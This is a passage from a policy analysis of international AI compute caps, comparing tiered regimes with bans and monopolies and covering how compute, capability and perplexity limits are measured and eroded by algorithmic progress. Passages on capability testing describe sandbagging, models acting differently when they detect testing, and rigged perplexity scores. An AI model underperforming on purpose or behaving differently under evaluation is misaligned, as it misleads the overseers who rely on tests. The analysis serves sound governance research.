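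A tiered regime has a more specific problem with skilled people. MIRI's drafters think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, and would forbid them to work on better general methods. Capped developers would pay many of the same people to look for such methods, because a company that cannot use more compute has a strong incentive to use what it has more efficiently. A full monopoly would reduce this danger by bringing the researchers into one body, but a government that seized the lab's main site would then get the best staff, chips and models at once.

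### When two tiers are better than a ban or a monopoly

A tiered regime differs from a ban by letting a joint lab work above the cap, and from a full monopoly by letting companies work below it. Whether it is better than a ban therefore depends on different conditions than whether it is better than a monopoly.

Let b be the chance that a ban ends in disaster because somebody breaks or leaves it, t the same chance under a tiered regime, and q the chance that the joint lab causes a disaster. If these are independent, the tiered regime is safer when q + (1 − q)t is less than b. Suppose that a ban has a 20 per cent chance of failing disastrously, and that the prospect of sharing in a joint lab halves this to 10 per cent. The tiered regime is then safer only if the lab's chance of causing a disaster is below about 11 per cent. If the lab does nothing to keep states inside the regime, t equals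 b, and the tiered regime cannot be safer than a ban, however careful the lab is. States might still want the lab for its scientific benefits, but they would accept extra risk to get them.

The tiered regime is the better option in this comparison only if the lab can contain models just above the cap, notice trouble before it becomes irreversible, and stop even when its members want results. In addition, either researchers must learn something from the lab's safety work that they could not learn below the cap, or states that would otherwise leave must stay because of the lab's benefits. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason to demand evidence of containment before the lab first goes above the cap. States could start with a ban and open the upper tier once the lab can supply that evidence.

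When the two-tier design is compared with a full monopoly, the risk from the lab itself matters less, because both designs have such a lab. Two tiers are better if they bring in important states that would reject a monopoly, and if the cap is far enough below the dangerous level of capability for members to detect a violation and respond before the violator reaches that level. A lower cap gives members more time, but it also leaves companies less to sell, which weakens the consent that the lower tier is supposed to win.

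## What the cap measures: compute, capability or risk

Member states need a unit of measurement to set a cap safely below the dangerous level. They can limit the compute used to train a model, the finished model's capabilities, or the harm it is likely to cause. An inspector can check the planned compute before training begins, but a developer must train the model before anyone can measure its capabilities. Estimating the harm also requires knowing who will use the model and how well society could withstand the damage.

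### Counting the arithmetic

For a language model, a simple formula gives the compute used in the main phase of training:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MAGIC's suggested cap would forbid that run, which falls below the EU's threshold. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so only those weights count in the calculation.

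The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it knows the total in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that companies have good reason to get the estimate right, because large runs cost millions of dollars and can occupy tens of thousands of chips.

An inspector can check the declared total against the hardware. An Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, the run in the example would need about 8,000 A100s for ten weeks. If the data centre's records show 20,000 at work over the same period, the developer would have to explain the difference. A cloud company can supply such records without seeing the model's design or its training data.

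Regulators have no standard way to count the compute used in a training run. Heim and Koessler consider the details unimportant as long as the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold every year. That is reasonable for a reporting rule, but under a cap, a twofold difference in the count could decide whether a run is legal.

### What the count leaves out

The formula covers only the phase in which the model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler estimate that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A developer at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore sell a model as useful as one trained with 5 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and no post-training. They would still leave post-training out of the count because, when they wrote, it usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as the main phase, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of among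 language models. Many companies also adapt the same base model repeatedly, and each would have to measure again. They suggest that regulators instead lower the threshold about tenfold to allow for better post-training.

Such a margin works only if post-training continues to take little compute and yield limited gains. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit on post-training rather than relying on those conditions.

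Inference compute is harder to cap because developers use it after the model is finished. Even many copies working together on one problem add nothing to the training total. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) therefore calls for hard caps on operating AI systems as well as on training them. But answering a million schoolchildren's questions may use as much compute as a week-long search for flaws in a bank's software. An inspector who sees only a data centre's total cannot tell the two apart, so a limit on inference would have to apply to each task or each group of linked copies.

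A compute cap is hard to apply to specialised models. Heim and Koessler report that biological design tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. A cap low enough to stop a dangerous biological tool would therefore stop nearly all general-purpose AI too. For this reason, the US executive order of 2023 set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, against 10²⁶ for others. Heim and Koessler doubt that this works for narrow tools, partly because so many laboratories could afford to cross even the lower threshold. Researchers also have little evidence that such tools improve predictably with compute. Data quality seems to matter more, and the formula for compute doesn't measure it.

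### The argument of 2024, and the law

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good measure of risk and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete. Scholefield and colleagues cite her for the point that scaling laws are observations about past models and may not hold for future ones.

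Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability and capability predicts risk, but each prediction is imprecise, so compute is only a "very crude proxy for risk". They defend it as a first filter that a regulator can apply early and cheaply to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. The regulator can then decide what their developers must do based on the evidence. A company also cannot easily avoid the threshold by using less compute, because with the same methods this would produce a worse model.

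Existing laws mostly follow this pattern. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may then argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model for other reasons, such as its number of users. In the United States, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, which left the matter largely to the states. California's governor vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, but signed another with the same threshold in 2025. That law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Both the EU and California count post-training compute toward the threshold, which Heim and Koessler advise against.

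None of these laws forbids training a model, so the case for using compute as a filter applies poorly to a cap. A developer whose harmless model is caught by a filter only has to do some paperwork and run a few tests, whereas a cap stops it from building the model and so from ever showing that it is harmless. Heim and Koessler say that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take, and a ban is the most drastic measure. They make an exception for thresholds so high that only a few rich companies reach them. By that reasoning, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to defend than one of 10²⁴.

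Evidence since 2024 supports Hooker on one point. Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 indicate that the base model of GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason before they answer. The figures make it hard to believe that counting the compute used in the main training phase would have tracked what OpenAI's models could do in those years. They do not directly refute Heim and Koessler, who thought post-training unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute, because they measure how well the base models predict text, not how much compute the models took.

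In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute has kept doubling every six months, the frontier is now nearly 30 times higher, and the EU's threshold covers models far behind it.

### Testing what the model can do

A capability cap avoids these problems by restricting dangerous capabilities directly. For example, it might forbid any model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. But testers can find a forbidden capability only after the developer has trained a model that has it, and by then thieves could have copied the weights.

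Developers can test unfinished models at intervals during training and stop when a score gets too close to the limit. How much warning this gives depends partly on the test. If only the final answer counts, a model that gets nine steps of a ten-step calculation right scores zero, then appears to acquire the skill suddenly when it also gets the last step right. Testers who gave credit for each step would see the progress earlier, but Heim and Koessler note that finding the right gradual measure is hard. Testers would also have to apply the best available post-training before testing, since a base model shows only some of the capabilities its users will later get from it.

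Scholefield and colleagues describe AI model testing as an immature science. Small changes in the wording of a question can considerably alter a model's score, and nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

Scholefield and colleagues also report an argument by a researcher named Righetti that failing a test of dangerous biological knowledge is stronger evidence than passing one. A model that fails is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice in a laboratory, where much can go wrong that no written question covers. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts get further towards a weapon with the model than without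 it. Such a trial would take months, so a cap could hardly require one before every release.

A low score on a capability test is reassuring only if the model tried to do well. Companies normally want high scores because they help sell models, but under a capability cap they would want low ones, at least on tests for the capabilities the cap forbids. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer could lower its score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable. It could train the model to refuse questions that resemble the test or answer them incorrectly, then reverse that training later. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

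A model may also underperform on tests without being instructed to. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Honest developers and inspectors could both misjudge a model that behaves differently under test. Testers can counter this by retraining the model to perform as well as it can on the task, but they need access to the weights. Capped developers may resist giving that access to an institution that also runs a competing laboratory.

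### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. It wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between when it predicts the next token, so lower is better. Its logarithm is the loss that developers try to reduce in training.

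Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that most techniques for improving AI only harness that intelligence. OpenAI's log-perplexity scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, by Pachocki's account, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's perplexity was equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the mathematical model's to choosing among about 2.1. Differences this small would need careful measurement if a treaty depended on them.

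A cap on perplexity has an advantage over a cap on compute because it also catches base models that improved through better training methods. Developers can forecast perplexity from smaller runs and check it throughout training, so a perplexity cap is easier to apply in time than a test for bioweapons skills.

Pachocki himself lists several drawbacks of perplexity, in a passage reproduced in Mint's *Explained*. Developers train on different data and measure perplexity on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It also does not capture progress outside the main training phase, above all the step-by-step reasoning that has made models far more capable. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models near that floor, smaller improvements in the score will represent larger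 gains in intelligence, so states would have to space the thresholds more closely.

Comparing scores across companies looks like the easiest problem to fix. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. OpenAI then let Microsoft use the same sample. Microsoft's MAI-2 scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two scores are directly comparable because both companies split text into tokens the same way. For companies that split it differently, Microsoft suggests counting bits per byte of text instead.

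The omission of post-training matters more, and Ivanov estimates its effect in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he compared the base model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, with the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress (uncertainty range 35 to 75 per cent) would have continued under a perplexity cap. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models. The estimate might well be too low if such a cap existed, since developers would put all their effort into the methods it didn't restrict.

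Developers could also rig perplexity. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite on ordinary text, yet it could be as capable as any other model. An inspector would notice that, but might not notice a model trained to predict the test sample slightly worse than it could. The sample would have to stay secret from the developers, so OpenAI's own code would not be suitable for testing OpenAI's models.

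The proposal is still far from a rule. Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. He expects new capabilities to appear at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, but says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. States that adopted a perplexity cap would therefore be guessing at which score models become dangerous, much as they would with a compute cap. To pass OpenAI's first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor what its models do. This condition concerns safeguards, and it could apply to a joint lab as easily as to a company.

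### Who decides what is tolerable

Governments ultimately want to prevent harm, and a cap on risk aims at that most directly. The CIGI convention defines both its limits, "tolerable" and "unacceptable", by risk. Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and much of that has little to do with the model. Heim and Koessler name the number and skill of people who would misuse it, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. If some laboratories stopped screening orders for dangerous DNA, a model that had been tolerable could become intolerable, and a capped developer could lose the right to its model through no act of its own.

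Engineers estimate the risk of a dam or an aircraft from accident records, but no comparable records exist for advanced AI. Suppose the tolerable limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and competent experts put a planned model's risk anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The developer may then go ahead if the regulator has to prove danger, but not if the developer has to prove safety. Scholefield and colleagues find both positions among the proposals. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, whereas Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil want "affirmative evidence of safety" from the developer.

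Who judges the models matters as much. A developer knows its own model best but has the most to lose from a strict verdict. The joint lab would have the expertise, but it would be ruling on its own competitors and would gain exclusive rights to every model it found too risky. Scholefield and colleagues would give the decision to a network of national AI safety institutes with the power to pause development. That would separate the judge from the lab, though the institutes answer to governments that may favour certain companies. Member states could instead vote on each decision, which would be the most legitimate option but the least technically informed.

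### Using one measure to correct another

These measures mostly have different weaknesses, so several proposals combine them. The effect of combining them depends on whether a model is forbidden when it exceeds either limit or only when it exceeds both.

Suppose developers plan 100 models, 10 of which would be dangerous. A compute cap alone misses 3 of the dangerous models and blocks 20 harmless ones. A capability test alone misses 4 dangerous models and flags 9 harmless ones. If their errors are independent, combining the two gives the following results.

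| Rule | Dangerous models allowed | Harmless models forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap only | 3 | 20 |
| Capability test only | 4 | 9 |
| Forbidden if over either limit | 1.2 | 27 |
| Forbidden only if over both | 5.8 | 2 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. If a capability test can tighten the compute cap, a model is forbidden when it exceeds either limit. This rule catches the small, efficient model that a FLOP count alone would allow, but it also forbids a larger number of harmless models. Sandbagging does limited damage, because a model that passes the test by sandbagging is still subject to the compute cap. For the rule to work, inspectors must test models below the cap, most naturally those between the reporting threshold and the cap. The test catches a model only after it has been trained, but states can then lower the compute cap before others train something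 similar.

A test that can loosen the cap allows harmless large models, but small dangerous models are never tested. Forethought's draft treaty works this way, because the joint project can approve runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. So does the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, in which audits and the power to pause begin only above a compute threshold. Successful sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on the test, also lets through models that a plain compute cap would have stopped.

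Combining two limits helps less when the same models escape both. A narrow biology tool needs little compute and might also score badly on a general test, so neither limit would catch it. States would need a separate threshold for biological data, or controls on the data itself. Compute and perplexity limits work better together for the main phase of training, because the perplexity limit catches a developer with improved methods, while a developer that rigs its perplexity score still faces the compute limit. Neither covers post-training, so the regime would also need something like MIRI's separate limit. Even then, a developer could take a model that complied with all three limits and use a thousand times more chips to run its reasoning.

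## How better algorithms wear down a fixed cap

Better algorithms bring legal models closer to the dangerous level even if the cap stays where it is. How soon the models reach that level depends on how much margin states left when they set the cap and how fast algorithms improve.

Let K be the cap, C the training compute that a dangerous model would need with today's methods, and g the factor by which methods improve each year. If g is 3, a result that takes 9 units of compute today will take 3 next year and 1 the year after. After t years, a run at the cap achieves what would take K × gᵗ FLOP today. Capped developers reach the dangerous level when K × gᵗ equals C, and solving for t gives

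t = ln(C/K) / ln(g)

Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and the danger begins at 10²⁷, 100 times higher. If methods improve threefold a year, the cap lasts ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years. It lasts 2.6 years at sixfold, 1.7 at sixteenfold and 1.1 at sixtyfold. Researchers published all four rates between March 2024 and December 2025.

Nobody knows C, the amount of compute at which the danger begins. If it were 10²⁶ FLOP, the cap would last only half as long. Starting with a lower cap also adds less time than one might expect. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a thousandth of Forethought's 10²⁷, but this adds only 6.3 years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and 20 months if they improve sixtyfold.

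To hold the ceiling permanently, states have to keep lowering the cap. They could wait until developers have used up the whole margin and then divide the cap by g every year. More cautiously, they could divide the cap by g every year from the start, as in the table, to keep the hundredfold margin.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a fixed cap of 10²⁵ FLOP fails | Cap after one year, margin kept | Cap after three years, margin kept |
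|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

If algorithms improved sixteenfold a year and the cap were lowered to match, after three years a single H100 at peak speed could reach the cap in four weeks. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that hidden facilities become harder to find as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, so the cap would be harder to enforce. Companies could make their models cheaper but not more capable, because each cut would offset a year of algorithmic progress.

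### Where the growth rates come from

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that had scores on the same standard texts. In this law, loss (the error in predicting text) falls with larger models, more training data and later dates, with the date standing in for better methods. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, so it fell nearly threefold a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. The estimate leaves out post-training.

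*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this estimate with two others, one of about threefold based on falling prices and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the scaling-law method assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and co-led the 2024 paper, reports a criticism that this assumption could bias the result in either direction. The true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

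The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models on one scale of capability, using results from 38 benchmarks, and described each model by

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes within one family gives an estimate of k, because models in a family share the same methods. The growth of b was then measured among the leading models. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, with twelve models between them. Changing only the family moves the estimate of progress from about fourfold to twentyfold, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold.

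The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. For different scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher found the least training compute that any model had needed to reach the score by each date, and fitted a line through the points. The compute needed fell by between twofold and 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score. The median was sixteenfold, and an average with subjective weights was nearly sixtyfold.

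A commenter suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the steep lines. Scher removed both, which lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but did not change the median. Two other objections are harder to answer. Newer models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and many of them use extra inference compute, which the method does not count. Both make the fall in training compute look steeper than it should. Scher expected a twentyfold fall for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

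Epoch AI reviewed these estimates and settled on about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. At tenfold, the cap in the example fails after two years. It would fail after 14 months at the top of the range and after 6.6 years at the bottom.

### Catching up and going first

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. Frontier progress is how much new methods improve the best models at a given level of compute. Researchers can observe catch-up progress directly. Frontier progress is harder to measure because they would have to know what a developer ten years ago could have achieved with today's chips, which nobody has tested.

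The frontier rate applies to a capability that nobody has yet reached. Catching up is usually easier, because a follower knows the result is possible, can often find out roughly how the leader got it, and can train on the stronger model's outputs (distillation, covered in a later section).

In a tiered regime, the joint lab would normally go first and capped developers would be catching up, which points to the higher figures. But as Epoch AI notes, distillation cannot take a developer past the best model it can access. If the joint lab kept its models to itself, capped developers could learn only from one another and from whatever older models were still in use, so they would approach the dangerous level at closer to the frontier rate. If the lab sold access to its best models, it would speed up the erosion of the cap. The value of g therefore depends partly on the joint lab's policy, as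 well as on how inventive outside researchers are.

### Whether a cap would slow progress

All these rates come from years in which developers kept training larger models. Some of the gains might have come from that growth in compute, which could not continue under a fixed cap.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular improvements to measure how much compute each one saved. Most changes since 2017 saved less than half the compute, and the saving was about the same for small and large runs. The big exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest target for loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

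When the paper extrapolates these results to the training runs of 2023, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it can reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. On this view, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas came from these two, whose benefits grew as developers trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, might slow algorithmic progress substantially.

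The difference between small runs and the frontier could be large. For the main phase of training, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates from this line of work as 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The cap in the example would last five years at the frontier rate and more than eleven at the rate for small runs.

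Eleven years is too hopeful for a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, because a run of that size is much larger than those the paper studied. Its experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and its extrapolation stops around 10²³. A developer allowed 10²⁵ already has the large gains that the paper credits to the transformer. It would miss any further gains that the transformer may bring in larger runs, and any new method that helps only above the cap. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. According to Epoch AI, models have since improved in a year when training compute grew little, probably because of better data.

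A cap could also slow progress by making better methods harder to find. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had needed to develop 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or to eight H100s. Nine needed almost no compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, slightly less than the cap at the bottom right of the table above, so even a cap that had fallen that far would have allowed them.

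These figures underestimate the compute the research used, because papers seldom report failed experiments and full-scale tests often come later. The requirements are also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation, excluding those that need almost no compute, will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which is still below a cap of 10²⁵. Barnett also considers limits on a developer's total compute over a period, but most proposed caps apply to a single training run, so a capped developer could legally run hundreds of experiments at once. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants strict limits, and still concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow this research dramatically.

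The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Researchers discovered the transformer using little compute, but most of its benefit appeared only when developers trained much larger models. A cap would therefore do little to stop developers below it from having ideas, but more to limit what they gain from some of them. It would also keep them from recognizing a few good ideas, since a method that looks mediocre in small tests may be excellent in large ones.

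A cap would give developers a stronger reason to look for more efficient algorithms, because they could no longer beat competitors by training a bigger model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and that the rest went into experiments and other training that never reached a public product. A cap on the size of a run would leave most of that work legal. Barnett thinks strong caps could plausibly shift research toward methods that suit small compute budgets, but nobody has measured how large that shift would be.

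On this evidence, progress under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would probably be slower than the sixteenfold or sixtyfold catch-up rates, but threefold looks optimistic and tenfold looks safer to plan for. Underestimating progress would be the worse mistake. States that plan for tenfold progress and get threefold will have held their companies back more than necessary, but if they plan for threefold and get sixteenfold, the cap will fail two and a half years earlier than they expect.

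### What happens to the joint lab's lead

The relative gap follows a different formula. If J is the compute in the joint lab's largest run, and its methods improve by a factor h each year while those of capped developers improve by g, then after t years the lab's advantage in effective compute is

(J/K) × (h/g)ᵗ

If everyone uses the same methods, h equals g and the advantage does not change. That is why the joint lab in the first section's example kept its hundredfold advantage after the ceiling had failed.

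The lab could make h larger than g by reading what others publish and keeping its own discoveries secret. If its methods improved sixfold a year and everyone else's threefold, its lead would double every year and reach 800-fold after three years. The ceiling would still fail after 4.2 years, because t in the first formula is finite for any g above 1. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly concludes that secrecy at the leading companies may considerably slow developers with small budgets, but that these developers still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops completely.

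The lab might gain more than capped developers even from a published method, since the transformer's advantage grew with scale. But its lead could also shrink, because many companies working only on efficiency might improve faster than one laboratory. If the companies improved sixfold a year and the lab threefold, a hundredfold lead would fall to 12.5-fold in three years. For that to happen, the companies would have to hide their methods from the lab, which would be difficult under rules like those in MIRI's draft, where developers disclose their code before training.

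Open-weight models show how quickly followers catch up when there is no cap. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a lag of three months and 7 points. The lag varies by benchmark, and was seven months on one about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's index as well, the real lag is closer to eight months.

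A joint lab could expect a longer lead than the four months by which open models lag, because makers of open models are free to train with as much compute as they can afford. If better methods cut the compute needed to catch up sixteenfold a year, four months of progress is equivalent to 2.5 times as much compute, and the hundredfold advantage in the example is equivalent to 20 months of progress. The open-model lag is therefore evidence that a cap would delay other developers, but also that the lab would have little lead if the cap were not enforced.

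### When AI does the research

AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI, so g may itself rise. Cunningham and colleagues model the loop. Better methods produce a more capable model, the model helps researchers find better methods, and those go into the next model. They call the result a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps speeding up without any additional staff or chips. For that to happen, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

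- how much efficiency rises with research effort
- how much effective research effort rises with the capability of the models
- how much capability rises with efficiency

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1 per cent. If their product is below 1, AI still helps, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so progress slows unless developers add people or chips.

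AI progress would enter a self-sustaining acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work. Their calculation, which they call rough, suggests that no such acceleration is under way, but the figure has been rising and they do not rule one out in the near future.

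Even a 9 per cent gain in research productivity per point could widen the gap between the tiers. If the gain compounds, a lead of 8 points, the size of the current open-model lag, would make the leader's research about twice as productive. A joint lab that used its best models for its own research, and kept both the models and the methods in-house, would raise h without raising g. The lab would still need enough chips to test the ideas its models produced.

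Capped developers could also use automation to help close the gap, because a cap on training does not stop them from running thousands of copies of a legal model to search for better methods. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may become very good at narrow, easily checked work, such as optimising algorithms, without improving as much at other things. Such a model might pass every test for biological or cyber capabilities and still speed up the erosion of the cap. Forethought's draft treaty would forbid this kind of model, but inspectors would have to recognise it to enforce the ban.

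Such a speed-up might be short. If training software uses chips at half their potential, research can at most double that. And if AI improves one part of training but not another, the slower part eventually limits overall progress. A cap would make these bottlenecks worse for capped developers because, unlike the joint lab, they could not test their ideas above it.

In the Epoch AI review, Ho also expects compute shortages to slow automated research. But he gives roughly a 15 per cent chance that efficiency would improve 100,000-fold in one year once AI research is automated. At that rate, the hundredfold margin in the example would last less than five months, and states would have to agree on a lower cap before anyone had properly measured the progress.

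## Who moves the cap, in which direction and by what rule

States that write a cap into a treaty also have to agree on how to change it, and they will face pressure both to lower it and to raise it. They must lower a cap set in FLOP as methods improve if they want to hold capability constant. They may raise a cap on capability, because a model that would be dangerous today may be tolerable once researchers can control it better and hospitals, software companies and governments have prepared for its misuse. OpenAI wants capability limits that loosen as confidence in safeguards grows.

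A cap in FLOP has to account for both better methods and society's growing tolerance for capable AI. The highest level of capability that society can tolerate can be measured by the compute needed to reach it with the methods of the start date. If that level grows by a factor of s each year and methods improve by a factor of g, a cap that tracks it must be multiplied by s/g each year. For example, if better defences double the tolerable level every year and methods improve tenfold, the cap falls fivefold a year, compared with tenfold if the tolerable level stayed constant. The cap rises only if s is greater than g.

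Heim and Koessler similarly argue that algorithmic progress sets an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. This is true only while the tolerable level of capability is not itself falling. If tests showed that a level thought to be safe let amateurs make a pathogen, s would drop below 1 and the cap would have to fall faster than methods improved.

They also give two reasons for raising a threshold. The first is that as chips get cheaper and methods improve, more start-ups and universities cross a reporting threshold, and the paperwork becomes a burden. This reason applies poorly to a cap, because more developers reaching the limit is a reason for caution. The second applies better: a threshold set low out of ignorance should rise if the models above it turn out to be harmless. But in a tiered regime, only the joint lab would have new models above the cap to study.

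### Schedules, conferences and triggers

The simplest rule is a schedule fixed in advance, such as a tenfold cut every January. Companies could plan for it, but states would have to choose the rate when estimates of yearly progress in methods range from twofold to fiftyfold. If they cut the cap threefold each year and methods improve tenfold, after three years a run at the cap would have 37 times the effective compute they intended.

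Even an inaccurate schedule for lowering the cap would be useful as a default, with each cut taking effect unless states vote to stop it. A government that wants its companies to advance would then have to win over other states. If each cut needed a vote instead, that government would only have to prevent agreement, because its companies could keep advancing under an unchanged cap as methods improved.

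The draft treaty in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, which Miotti expects to fall. A separate article makes the proposed international agency responsible for adjusting it, so states that signed the treaty could still disagree about whether the parties or the agency makes the final decision. Neither article contains a voting rule.

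If methods become ten times more efficient each year, a cap set at one annual conference will allow ten times the intended effective compute by the next. States would need to review the cap about every three and a half months to keep that increase below twofold. Heim and Koessler recommend checking reporting thresholds at least every couple of months, and an outdated reporting threshold does less harm than an outdated cap.

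States could instead tie the cap to test results. Inspectors might test every model trained near the cap, and the cap would fall by a set factor whenever a model showed a forbidden skill. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains parts of such a system. Its technical agency would use models trained between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to track how fast methods were improving, and could pause a whole class of training runs if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities. Tying the cap to tests avoids relying on a forecast, but a capability test can detect the first dangerous model only after it has been trained.

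Raising the cap in response to evidence of safety is harder to automate. Miotti asks for "compelling evidence". MIRI's drafters suggest somewhat more specific conditions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work. An arbitrator could check whether the record covers five years, but could hardly check whether the consensus is established. Raising the cap would therefore probably still require a vote, with these conditions as a guide.

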